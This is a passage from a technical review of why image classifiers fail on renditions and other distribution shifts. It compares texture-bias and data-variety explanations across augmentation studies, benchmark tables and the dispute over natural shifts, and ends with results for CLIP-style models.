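The best-performing network in the comparison, DeepAugment with AugMix, also seems to have done more than replace texture with shape. The researchers filtered photographs to leave only broad patterns or only fine ones, and measured how much of its normal accuracy each network kept. With only broad patterns, DeepAugment with AugMix kept 84% and the standard network kept 63%. With only fine patterns, they kept 9% and 1%. Fine patterns carry much of an image's texture, so a network that had merely stopped using texture should not have improved on both. The results fit better with a network that learned to use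 whatever information is left, which is closer to the explanation based on variety.

### Same mixtures, different labels

Three of the augmented networks allow a more direct comparison of variety and texture as explanations. They were trained on images that combine the shape of one photograph with the texture of another, a technique by Yingwei Li and colleagues. Each image was labelled with the shape's class for one network, the texture's class for another, and a weighted combination of the two for the third.

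| Label for the mixed images | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 20 | 75.3 | 36.8 | 24.3 |
| Shape | 28 | 76.2 | 40.6 | 27.9 |
| Both | 26 | 76.9 | 40.8 | 28.4 |

All three networks trained on the same kind of mixture, so they had about the same variety of images. But the texture-labelled network scored barely higher than the standard network on either set of renditions, and about four points lower than the shape-labelled one on both. If variety were enough, the texture-labelled network should have improved as much as the others.

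This is probably the strongest support for the texture account in these results. It suggests that strange-looking images help with renditions only if the labels reward the network for ignoring texture. But style transfer usually changes colour along with texture, so the network may have learned to ignore colour as well. Rewarding both shape and texture also worked slightly better than rewarding shape alone, so a network doesn't have to give up texture to do better on renditions.

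### Augmentations that leave texture alone

If networks failed on renditions only because they rely on texture, shifting or rotating the training photographs should not improve their accuracy on renditions. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes, each with one of 39 augmentations. They tested each network on five altered styles (sketches, edge-filtered images, silhouettes, stylised images and cue-conflict images) and on twelve kinds of noise, blur and other degradation.

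Shifting the training photographs sideways raised average accuracy on the five styles from 28.9% to 33.2%. Shifting them vertically raised it to 32.6%, and rotating them raised it to 30.7%. These transformations move an object without changing its surface.

Each augmented network trained on twice as many images as the baseline, so part of the improvement could come from longer training. Longer training is unlikely to explain all of it, because a network trained with one type of grid distortion also trained on twice as many images and gained only 0.4 points. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that shifting helps because ImageNet's objects are usually in the centre of the picture. A standard network may have come to depend on that position, which is a cue unrelated to texture.

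Across the 39 augmentations, networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the altered styles and worse on the degraded images. Golpayegani and colleagues conclude that raising shape bias does not cause robustness in general. But for renditions alone, their results are compatible with the texture account. The correlation between shape bias and accuracy on the altered styles is partly built in, because the cue-conflict images used to calculate shape bias are also one of the five styles.

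### Animals and artefacts

Texture may also be the better clue for some objects. In *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) selected 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects from ImageNet, with about 1,300 images per class. They trained some ResNet-50s on versions of the photographs that kept mainly shape, such as edge drawings, and others on photographs cut into a grid with the pieces shuffled, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the texture.

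The networks trained on texture recognised more of the animals than those trained on shape (75% against 68%), but fewer of the artefacts (64% against 72%). When the test images were corrupted, the texture-trained networks still had a small advantage on animals (26% against 24%), while the shape-trained networks had a large one on artefacts (33% against 20%). Shuffled pieces contain some local contours as well as texture, so the experiment slightly overstates how well networks can classify from texture alone.

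A network trained on ordinary photographs of all 128 classes showed the same division, with a texture bias on cue-conflict images of 79% for animals and 60% for artefacts. Texture bias therefore looks more like a reasonable use of the features that identify each kind of object in photographs than a general defect, though it becomes a problem when an object's surface changes.

More than half of ImageNet-R's 200 classes are animals. If reliance on texture causes the failures, networks should lose more accuracy on renditions of animals than of artefacts, at least after allowing for how similar some of the animal classes are. Qiu and colleagues don't break down their rendition scores this way, although their dataset would allow it.

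They do report overall accuracy on the renditions that belong to their 128 classes, in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| CutMix | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Mixup | 32.7 | 27.1 |
| AugMix | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| STAR | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 38.4 | 43.4 |

Stylized-ImageNet has the best score on both sets, as the texture account would predict. Qiu and colleagues note that the comparison may be slightly unfair, because the paintings used for style transfer share some styles with the test images, so training on Stylized-ImageNet would expose the model to renditions. AugMix uses no artworks, yet it achieves more than three quarters of Stylized-ImageNet's improvement on ImageNet-R and about three fifths on ImageNet-Sketch. Exposure to painted styles therefore can't explain most of the improvement from augmentation, though it may explain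 why Stylized-ImageNet does so well on sketches.

STAR, Qiu and colleagues' own method, gives a network three final classifiers. One trains on images with altered colours, which encourages it to use shape, and another on shifted, sheared and rotated images, which encourages it to use texture. The third trains on both kinds. A small additional component sets the weight of each classifier for each image. STAR was 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 0.5 points more accurate on ImageNet-Sketch than a version in which all three classifiers had the same training. The advantage is small, but it is another sign that keeping texture available doesn't prevent a network from improving on renditions.

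Qiu and colleagues also compared a shape-biased network with a texture-biased one on corrupted photographs. The shape-biased network was more accurate on average (45.6% against 41.3%), but the texture-biased one did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the picture. Relying on shape is a weakness when a change damages contours more than surfaces.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches of the same objects

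ImageNet-R can't separate texture from abstraction, because its cartoons and paintings show different objects in different poses. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *From photos to sketches* by having a professional artist draw the same 42 objects at two levels of abstraction. The "drawings" changed the colour and texture of the photographs a great deal but followed their contours closely. The "sketches" had less detail and distorted both the contours and the size of some features. All the pictures, including the photographs, had the original background removed.

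VGG-16, the plain convolutional network, recognised about 33 of the 42 objects in photographs (79%), six in drawings (14%) and one in sketches (2%). People who typed a name for each picture did almost as well on drawings as on photographs, and only slightly worse on sketches.

The contours were nearly the same and the background could not have caused the fall from 79% to 14%, which leaves colour, texture and the way a line looks compared with a natural edge as possible causes. Singer and colleagues then tested a VGG-16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. It did better than the ordinary network on drawings but not on sketches, which also distort the object's contours. Making texture a less useful clue therefore helped only when the artist had kept the contours.

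They also looked at where in the network the problem arises. For each layer, they measured how similar the network's responses to each pair of objects were, first among the photographs and then among the drawings. The two sets of similarities agree when pairs that produce similar responses as photographs, such as a dog and a cat, also do so as drawings. The sets agreed closely in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones.

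This suggests that the early filters work fairly well on line drawings. To check, Singer and colleagues froze the first ten convolutional layers and trained only the later ones on about 51,000 images from ImageNet-Sketch. The network then did equally well on photographs and drawings. So the early layers, trained only on photographs, supplied enough information to recognise the drawings, but before this training the later layers had not been using it properly.

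These results fit both the texture account and the exposure account. The later layers may have put too much weight on texture, which training on drawings would correct, or they may never have learned which combinations of lines correspond to which object. Exposure to drawings worked better than making texture uninformative, since it removed the difference between drawings and photographs entirely. But ImageNet-Sketch drawings teach a network both to rely less on texture and to recognize objects from lines.

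Neither explanation accounts for the failures on sketches. The network recognised few sketches even after training on tens of thousands of drawings. The sketch set is small and comes from one artist, so the exact figures mean little, but the failure persisted after both kinds of training. Abstraction seems to be a separate difficulty, which ImageNet-R's cartoons and origami probably also present.

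### Which wrong answers do networks give?

The texture account also predicts the kind of mistake a network will make. It should tend to mistake a plush elephant for something soft and woolly, and a bronze dog for something made of metal. Hendrycks and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* all report how often networks misclassify renditions, but not which wrong classes they choose.

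AlexNet's mistakes on sketches don't help much in judging whether networks rely on texture, because line drawings have little texture to match. Apart from the Afghan hound that it called a mop, the mistakes mostly seem to follow the local shape of the lines.

ImageNet-R's toys and sculptures would be a better test of reliance on texture, because they have real surfaces made of a different material from the objects they depict. People could judge which classes share those surfaces, and researchers could then check whether wrong answers fall into those classes more often than they do for photographs of the same objects. If DeepAugment works by reducing reliance on texture, it should remove a larger share of these errors than of others.

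### How much of the failure is due to texture?

Augmentation with style transfer narrows ResNet-50's gap on ImageNet-R from 56.0 to 49.6 points, or by 11%. DeepAugment with AugMix narrows it to 45.2 points, or by 19%. Even if all of the larger improvement came from reduced reliance on texture, about four fifths of the gap would remain.

That doesn't put an upper limit on the role of texture, because the augmented networks still use it. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet is a harder test. Despite its strong shape bias, it misclassifies 60% of ImageNet-R and 70% of ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy drops 30 points from photographs to ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 52 for the standard network. But 16 points of that 22-point difference come from doing worse on photographs, and six from doing better on sketches.

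Reliance on texture is therefore very likely one cause of the failures, because the comparison of shape labels with texture labels is hard to explain otherwise. The effect is about four points on each test set for that method, and a different method might achieve more. On present evidence, though, texture accounts for a minority of the errors, and the original argument from augmentation was overstated.

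Reliance on local contours may explain much of the rest. Doshi and colleagues found that training on Stylized-ImageNet hardly improved a network's ability to recognise how an object's parts fit together. A network can therefore lose its texture bias and still depend on small details that an artist has redrawn.

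## Why does the same augmentation not help on other shifts?

If DeepAugment and similar methods work by changing the surface of the training photographs, they should do little when a test changes something else. Hendrycks and colleagues tested them on shops in another country, clothes seen from other angles, photographs with real blur, and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 fails on them. DeepAugment, which had lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions by six points, helped with the blurred photographs but barely helped on the others.

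### Shops in another country

StreetView StoreFronts consists of pictures of businesses that an object detector cropped from Google's street photographs. Machine learning models and human annotators matched the pictures to Google Maps listings, which provide the labels. A classifier has to choose among 20 types of business, such as bakery, bank and dentist.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 200,000 of these pictures, all taken in the United States, Mexico or Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system. Four other test sets each change only one of the three attributes. One uses an older camera, two use earlier years, and one uses pictures from France, so a rise in error on the French pictures can't come from the camera or the year. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the gap between France and the original source in percentage points.

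| Training | Same source | Older camera | 2017 | 2018 | France | Gap for France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 28.6 | 27.7 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 29.5 |
| Speckle noise | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 | 28.9 |
| Style transfer | 29.9 | 31.3 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 59.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepAugment | 30.5 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 59.1 | 28.6 |
| AugMix | 26.6 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 28.8 |

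Changing the camera or the year barely affects the error, so augmentation has almost no added error to reduce. On French shops, the error is roughly double that on North American shops, whichever training method is used. DeepAugment's error is higher than the standard network's by 3.3 points on North American shops and 2.4 points on French ones, so the gap between the two regions narrows from 29.5 to 28.6 points.

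That narrowing isn't evidence of a benefit. With about 10,000 pictures in each test set, chance alone gives each gap a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. A gap that narrows because the network got worse on the home test set isn't useful. AugMix has the lowest error in France, but the improvement is only 1.3 points, and about half of it also appears on the home test set.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ noticeably in architecture and storefront design, but they found no consistent visible sign of the camera or year. They don't explain why DeepAugment did worse on North American shops, even though it had slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. One possible reason is that a distortion that leaves an elephant recognisable could easily make the small lettering on shop signs unreadable.

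### Clothes from other angles

For DeepFashion Remixed, Hendrycks and colleagues rearranged an existing collection of clothing photographs. The 48,000 training images show garments at medium size, partly hidden, from the side or back, and without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these attributes. A picture can contain several of the 13 garment types, so the score is mean average precision. For each type, it measures how consistently the model ranks pictures that contain the garment above those that don't, with 100 for a perfect ranking.

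| Training | Same source | Average of eight shifts | Heavily hidden | Not worn | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 55.1 | 41.2 | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| Random erasure | 78.9 | 56.4 | 42.6 | 53.4 | 39.9 |
| DeepAugment | 79.7 | 56.3 | 42.8 | 54.6 | 38.3 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 57.3 | 42.8 | 57.3 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer | 80.2 | 57.1 | 43.2 | 58.4 | 37.6 |

DeepAugment raised the average score on the shifted sets by 1.2 points and the score on ordinary test images by 2.1, so the gap between them grew from 22.5 to 23.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method improved scores on the shifted sets by much more than its general improvement would explain.

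The one exception to the average is clothes that nobody is wearing, where style transfer gained 7.9 points, almost half of its total gain over the eight sets. It is not obvious why repainted pictures should help there, and it is hard to know how seriously to take the gain without error bars, since one of the test sets has only 480 images.

Neither random erasure nor style transfer was especially helpful for heavily hidden clothing. Random erasure gained 1.4 points there, about the same as on ordinary test images, and style transfer gained 2.0, less than its general gain of 2.6. Random erasure ought to help most with hidden clothing, because it imitates it by deleting rectangles from the training pictures, but a deleted rectangle may be a poor imitation of an arm or a handbag.

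### Difficult photographs and real blur

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen from a large set of downloaded images because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ResNet-50 gets 2.2% of them right. DeepAugment raises this to 3.5%, and combining it with AugMix gives 3.9%, while style transfer alone gives 2.0%. The deeper ResNet-152 reaches 6.1%, and CBAM, the self-attention add-on that barely helped with renditions, reaches 6.9%.

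ImageNet-A measures small improvements to ResNet-50 poorly because of how its images were chosen. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many networks' ImageNet-A scores against their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The augmented ResNet-50s lie where the slope changes. Their low scores show that they still misclassify most of the photographs ResNet-50 fails on, but a gain of 1.3 points on ImageNet-A isn't comparable with a gain of six on renditions.

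Of the four sets, Real Blurry Images is the only one on which augmentation clearly helped. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs in 100 classes. ResNet-50's error was 58.7%. DeepAugment lowered it to 54.2%, and DeepAugment with AugMix lowered it to 51.7%. ResNet-152 had an error of 54.3% with no special augmentation. With so few images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the seven-point gain from combining DeepAugment and AugMix is probably real.

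The same networks improved more on artificial blur. Their average error on the four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C fell from 65% to 55% with DeepAugment and to 45% with both methods. So the gain on real blur was between a third and a half of the gain on artificial blur.

### Indifference to particular changes

A network trained on altered copies of a picture with the same label learns to give the same answer whether or not a picture has been altered in that way. DeepAugment might turn a bakery's wall purple and mottled, so the network learns that the wall's colour and finish don't matter. But the windows, awning and doorway are still those of a North American bakery, and nothing in training teaches the network to ignore them. DeepAugment helps with renditions and blur because they also mostly change how surfaces look.

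On this account, an augmentation should help more the closer it comes to the change in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how close that was. They took a network trained on undistorted images and recorded how much an alteration changed the values in its last hidden layer, averaged over a fixed set of pictures. If f(a) is the average change for one randomly drawn augmentation a, A is a large sample of such augmentations, and m is the average change for a corruption, the distance between the two is

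$$d=\min_{a\in A}\lVert f(a)-m\rVert$$

The formula uses only the closest augmentation in the sample because a network needs just a few similar examples. Networks trained on a mixture of speckled and motion-blurred pictures had low error on speckled ones unless almost none of the training pictures had speckles.

They then trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. The distance predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception. Some of the similarities were unplanned. None of the operations was a motion blur, but networks trained with geometric changes did much better on motion blur, probably because overlaid copies look blurred, as they do in AugMix. Colour changes did not help with motion blur.

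As a stricter test, Mintun and colleagues devised 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted these ten so that a standard ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on them as on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
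| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment kept a little over half of its benefit on average, but the results varied widely. Its error fell from 79.0% to 50.9% on single-frequency noise and rose from 49.4% to 53.9% on pictures covered by a checkerboard. Similarity clearly matters, but DeepAugment kept more of its benefit than we would expect if augmentations helped only on similar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad augmentations may have a better chance of resembling a new corruption.

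*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) theorizes instead that an augmentation helps with many kinds of shift if some of its altered copies stay very close to the original picture, whether or not they resemble the test images. In the paper's experiments, every augmentation that met this condition improved overall robustness compared with training without augmentation. But the tests covered only corruptions, adversarial perturbations and two collections of pictures in varied styles. They included nothing like a change of country, so the theory has not yet been shown to explain the storefront results.

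### Augmentations made for a known shift

Corruptions are all changes of appearance. For other shifts, better evidence comes from researchers who designed an augmentation around a known difference.

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six sets of images. In each set, they chose one attribute as the label and another as a distraction, such as shape and colour, or tumour and hospital. They made the two attributes coincide in training, or made some values of the distraction rare or absent. Simple augmentation helped when it varied the attribute that shifted. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of simple objects where colour was the distraction, but harmful on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. No method was best everywhere, and Wiles and colleagues found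 no way to pick the best one from the dataset alone.

Colour does vary between those hospitals, because they stain their slides differently. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific change of colour on the same slides, varying only the strength of the two stains that laboratories use. Accuracy on slides from new hospitals reached 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. To help on these slides, an augmentation evidently has to change colour in the way that it varies between hospitals.

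Gao and colleagues also showed that randomising everything that varies can remove useful information. In photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, each camera has its own background. The exact trees are irrelevant, but whether the background is savanna or rainforest is a good clue to the species. When the researchers cut out animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds, the score at new cameras rose from 30.2 to 34.7, on a scale of 100 that counts every species equally. It rose to 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. With recordings of bird calls, the score rose from 27.8 to 33.7 when they mixed recordings freely across regions, and to 37.8 when they mixed them only within a region.

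Their theory explains why ordinary augmentation does so little for shifts like these. It treats the prediction as a weighted sum of features, some of which vary between environments, such as cameras or hospitals. With D training environments and p features that vary between them, the expected error in new environments, above that of the best possible model, is at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

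where C is the extra error of a model that ignores all the varying features. This holds even with unlimited images from each environment. In the researchers' simulations, p was 505, of which only five features were useful. With 50 environments, the extra error is at least 90% of C. Ordinary augmentations, such as mirror images, have the same lower bound, because they vary things that differ within every environment and leave the 505 features alone. An augmentation that randomises the 500 useless ones leaves only five to learn. The extra error then shrinks roughly as (log D)/D once there are enough environments.

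ResNet-50 is not a weighted sum, so the formula is only a guide. Still, the storefront network was trained on images from three countries, where many architectural details might correlate with each type of business. Changing the textures of the walls in those images would not help the network learn which details also correlate with business type in France.

### Newer tests on real shifts

Augmentation can help with some geographic shifts. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) trained classifiers in one country to identify crops from measurements over a growing season, and tested them in another. The main effect of changing country was a difference in planting dates, which is simple to imitate by moving the training sequences earlier or later in the year. Doing this to the French training data raised accuracy in the United States from 73.3% to 79.4%.

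*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) used augmentation closer to DeepAugment. It trained networks to mark shadows in aerial photographs of two cities out of Chicago, Miami and Phoenix, then tested them on the third. Networks were scored out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true shadow areas. Altering the colour, lighting, contrast, blur and noise of the training images narrowed the average gap between these networks and ones trained on the test city from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

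Despite this apparent improvement, only two of the nine gaps narrowed under the rule Mittal and colleagues had set beforehand, while one widened and six counted as unchanged. The rule counted only changes larger than twice the standard deviation of the gap when the same network was retrained from different random starts. For some combinations of network and city, that standard deviation was above four points. The storefront results have no such check, so differences of a point or two there deserve little weight.

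Ordinary augmentation can help on some real shifts. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) found that strong general augmentation was the only remedy tested that gave a consistent, statistically significant benefit on a dataset from another source. Such datasets may differ mainly in lighting and cameras, which would make the result unsurprising.

Changes in an object's position or viewpoint can cause large failures even when its surface stays the same. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) rotated single objects within photographs and filled in the background behind them. The average precision of five object detectors fell to 57% of its usual level, averaged over the degrees of rotation. Training on pictures that altered how objects related to their backgrounds improved detection on both the altered and the original photographs.

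The pattern is even clearer in robotics. According to *InfiNoVA* (2026), a robot trained with a camera in one position succeeded in only 7.5% of attempts when the camera moved, down from about 65%. Adding artificial views from other positions to its training data raised this to 40.5%. Another augmentation method, VISTA, left it at 7.5%, so how well an augmentation imitates a shift seems to matter, as well as which kind of shift it imitates.

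*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with this account. Training the robot-control model π0.5 on camera pictures shifted by up to ten pixels raised its success rate with unfamiliar viewpoints from 45.7% to 57.7%, as expected. But it raised the success rate with sensor noise even more, from 40.7% to 54.4%, although shifting a picture adds no noise. Golpayegani and colleagues' finding that sideways shifts help with drawings is similarly puzzling. Some augmentations evidently have benefits beyond the changes they imitate, and nobody can yet predict which ones will.

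### Is the problem too little variety?

Hendrycks and colleagues offer two explanations for the storefront results. Augmentation may work mainly by countering texture bias, which would help little with storefronts in France. Alternatively, existing augmentations may not be varied enough to cover "high-level semantic shifts" such as a change in architectural style.

The first explanation is too narrow to cover augmentation in general, because artificial camera views and shifted growing seasons help and have nothing to do with texture. It could still be true of DeepAugment. The second explanation is close to the matching account if it means that the right kind of variety was missing, but it makes a different prediction if it means that more variety of any kind would help.

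An experiment could separate these possibilities. One network would train on North American shops that an image generator had redrawn in various architectural styles, keeping the type of business. A second would train on the same shops with the buildings unchanged but with an equally large number of new colours, noises and filters. If augmentation works only by countering texture bias, neither method should help much in France. If any added variety is enough, both should help. If the match between the augmentation and the shift matters, only the redrawn shops should lower the error there.

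The redrawn styles would have to be invented. If a generator drew French shops, the network would see examples of what it is about to be tested on, and the improvement could come from that rather than from variety. Some existing evidence for variety has the same problem. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports that training on generated images gave better results than DeepAugment and AugMix, on both ordinary ImageNet photographs and natural shifts. The generated images were more varied, but the generator had also learned from other pictures.

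No one can run this experiment on the original storefronts, because Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days. That limit is also why they tested only augmentations, not larger networks or extra training data. All known results on these pictures come from one architecture trained in five ways, with no reported error bars, and another architecture might well have behaved differently. In the robot experiments, laying random images over the camera picture worked better than shifting it for π0.5, but worse for a second model, GR00T N1.5.

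### The dispute over natural shifts

The mixed results are part of a disagreement about whether progress on artificial tests carries over to real ones. Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet classifiers and found that most methods for improving robustness helped little on natural shifts, which they defined as test sets of unmodified images.

Their measure allows for the fact that a generally better classifier also does better on shifted images. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard networks on ordinary photographs against their accuracy on the shifted set, and fitted a line after rescaling both. If β(x) is the accuracy the line predicts for a network that scores x on ordinary photographs, the effective robustness of a network f is

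$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

A network on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is. Almost every network was close to the line on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected to match ImageNet's. The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and even their gains were small and inconsistent. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (about 0.25).

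Responding to an earlier version of this work, Hendrycks and colleagues called their ImageNet-R results "clear evidence" against the hypothesis that such methods cannot help with natural shifts. They made the same argument from Real Blurry Images, where every method that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse on both artificial and real blur.

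In reply, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison and got the same result. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix classified about 47% of the renditions correctly, where the line predicts about 37%, giving it an effective robustness of 10.2 points. But DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in a variety of scenes. On still frames from videos, it did about as well as training on several artificial corruptions.

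So the two groups agree on most of the facts. Taori and colleagues claimed only that most methods help little on most of the natural shifts they tested, and the storefront and clothing results support that. The ImageNet-R results disprove the stronger claim that augmentation can't help with any natural shift. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the conflict comes from the choice of tests, since training on an artificial change should help with a real change that looks similar but not with one that looks different. The correlations are compatible with this. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard networks, but 0.76 among those with a robustness method other than adversarial training or extra data.

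Renditions are natural by Taori and colleagues' definition, because artists and toymakers changed the appearance of the objects, not the people who built the test. They are not typical, though, because renditions and real blur resemble the effects of augmentation on a photograph more closely than the other natural shifts in this dispute do. Researchers often group renditions with quite different tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, lists ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as natural distribution shifts. DeepAugment with AugMix gains 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-A, so an average over such a group would not represent either result.

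Renditions also change more than the surface of an image. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test that applies shifts gradually to generated images, notes that ImageNet-R also contains heavy changes of shape and perspective. DeepAugment does not imitate these changes, which may be one reason most of the gap on renditions remains after training with it.

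## Do models trained on web images recognise shape, or have they seen renditions before?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned only from ImageNet, and even the best of them misclassified nearly half of ImageNet-R. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet make far fewer mistakes. They may have learned to recognise objects by shape, or they may have trained on many renditions, since the web is full of cartoons, logos and toys.

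### Instagram and ImageNet-21K

This problem arose when Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R. They tested a ResNeXt-101 that was trained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures and then trained on ImageNet. Its error on renditions was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network without the Instagram training. The Instagram training also narrowed the gap between error on renditions and error on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes from 51.3 to 20.1 points. That reduction was more than three times what DeepAugment with AugMix achieved on the same architecture.

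ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images in 21,000 classes. Pretraining on it lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions only from 63.9% to 62.8%. ImageNet's makers had tried to exclude renditions, while Instagram has many. Hendrycks and colleagues could not inspect the Instagram pictures, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for a network trained on them. They treated ImageNet-21K as the better-controlled test and concluded that pretraining hardly helps with renditions.

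The comparison between ImageNet-21K and Instagram is loose, because the Instagram collection was about 70 times larger, the network was bigger and the labels were hashtags. But ImageNet-21K did help with difficult photographs, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%, far more than any augmentation did. More photographs therefore improved the recognition of photographs but did little for drawings. Instagram improved both, raising ResNeXt-101's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 10.2% to 45.4%, so it must have contributed more than exposure to renditions.

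### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP made the question more pressing. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the model, which learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes each picture's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions.

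To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and CLIP picks the closest one. If f is the image network, g the text network and t_c the caption for class c, the answer for a picture x is

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\ \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_c)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Researchers call CLIP's method zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

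The largest of the original CLIP models classified 88.9% of ImageNet-R and 60.2% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. Later experiments mostly use a smaller version, ViT-B/32. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that this version scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R, 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 63.4% on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet does better on the photographs, at 77.2%, but much worse on ImageNet-R, at 39.8%, and ImageNet-Sketch, at 27.6%.

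"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, reported that zero-shot models reduced the usual loss of accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. It cautioned that the cause could be the large and varied training set or the use of language. In the same paper, fitting a new final classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's photographs lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 2.8 points and removed most of the extra robustness. The features were unchanged, so a classifier can lose some of its ability with drawings just by adapting to photographs.

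*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested whether language was responsible for CLIP's robustness. It compared CLIP models trained on ImageNet pictures and their captions with ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. At the same accuracy on photographs, the two did about equally well on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Captions alone therefore don't make a model robust. The training pictures are the most likely cause, though the experiment doesn't show which property of them matters.

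### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's model of that name with other models that match pictures to text, including Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) and CoCa, a Google model from 2022. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, with the small CLIP for comparison.

| Model | Photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
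|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| Perception Encoder, base size | 78.4 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
| CoCa | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |

ImageNet-R no longer separates the strongest models. The last three models score within 0.1 points of each other, which is about the standard error of a single score, and the best result has hardly changed since 2022. These models misclassify about 3.5% of the images, and Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 1.5% of the images are mislabelled. ImageNet-R can still separate smaller models, such as the two base-size ones.

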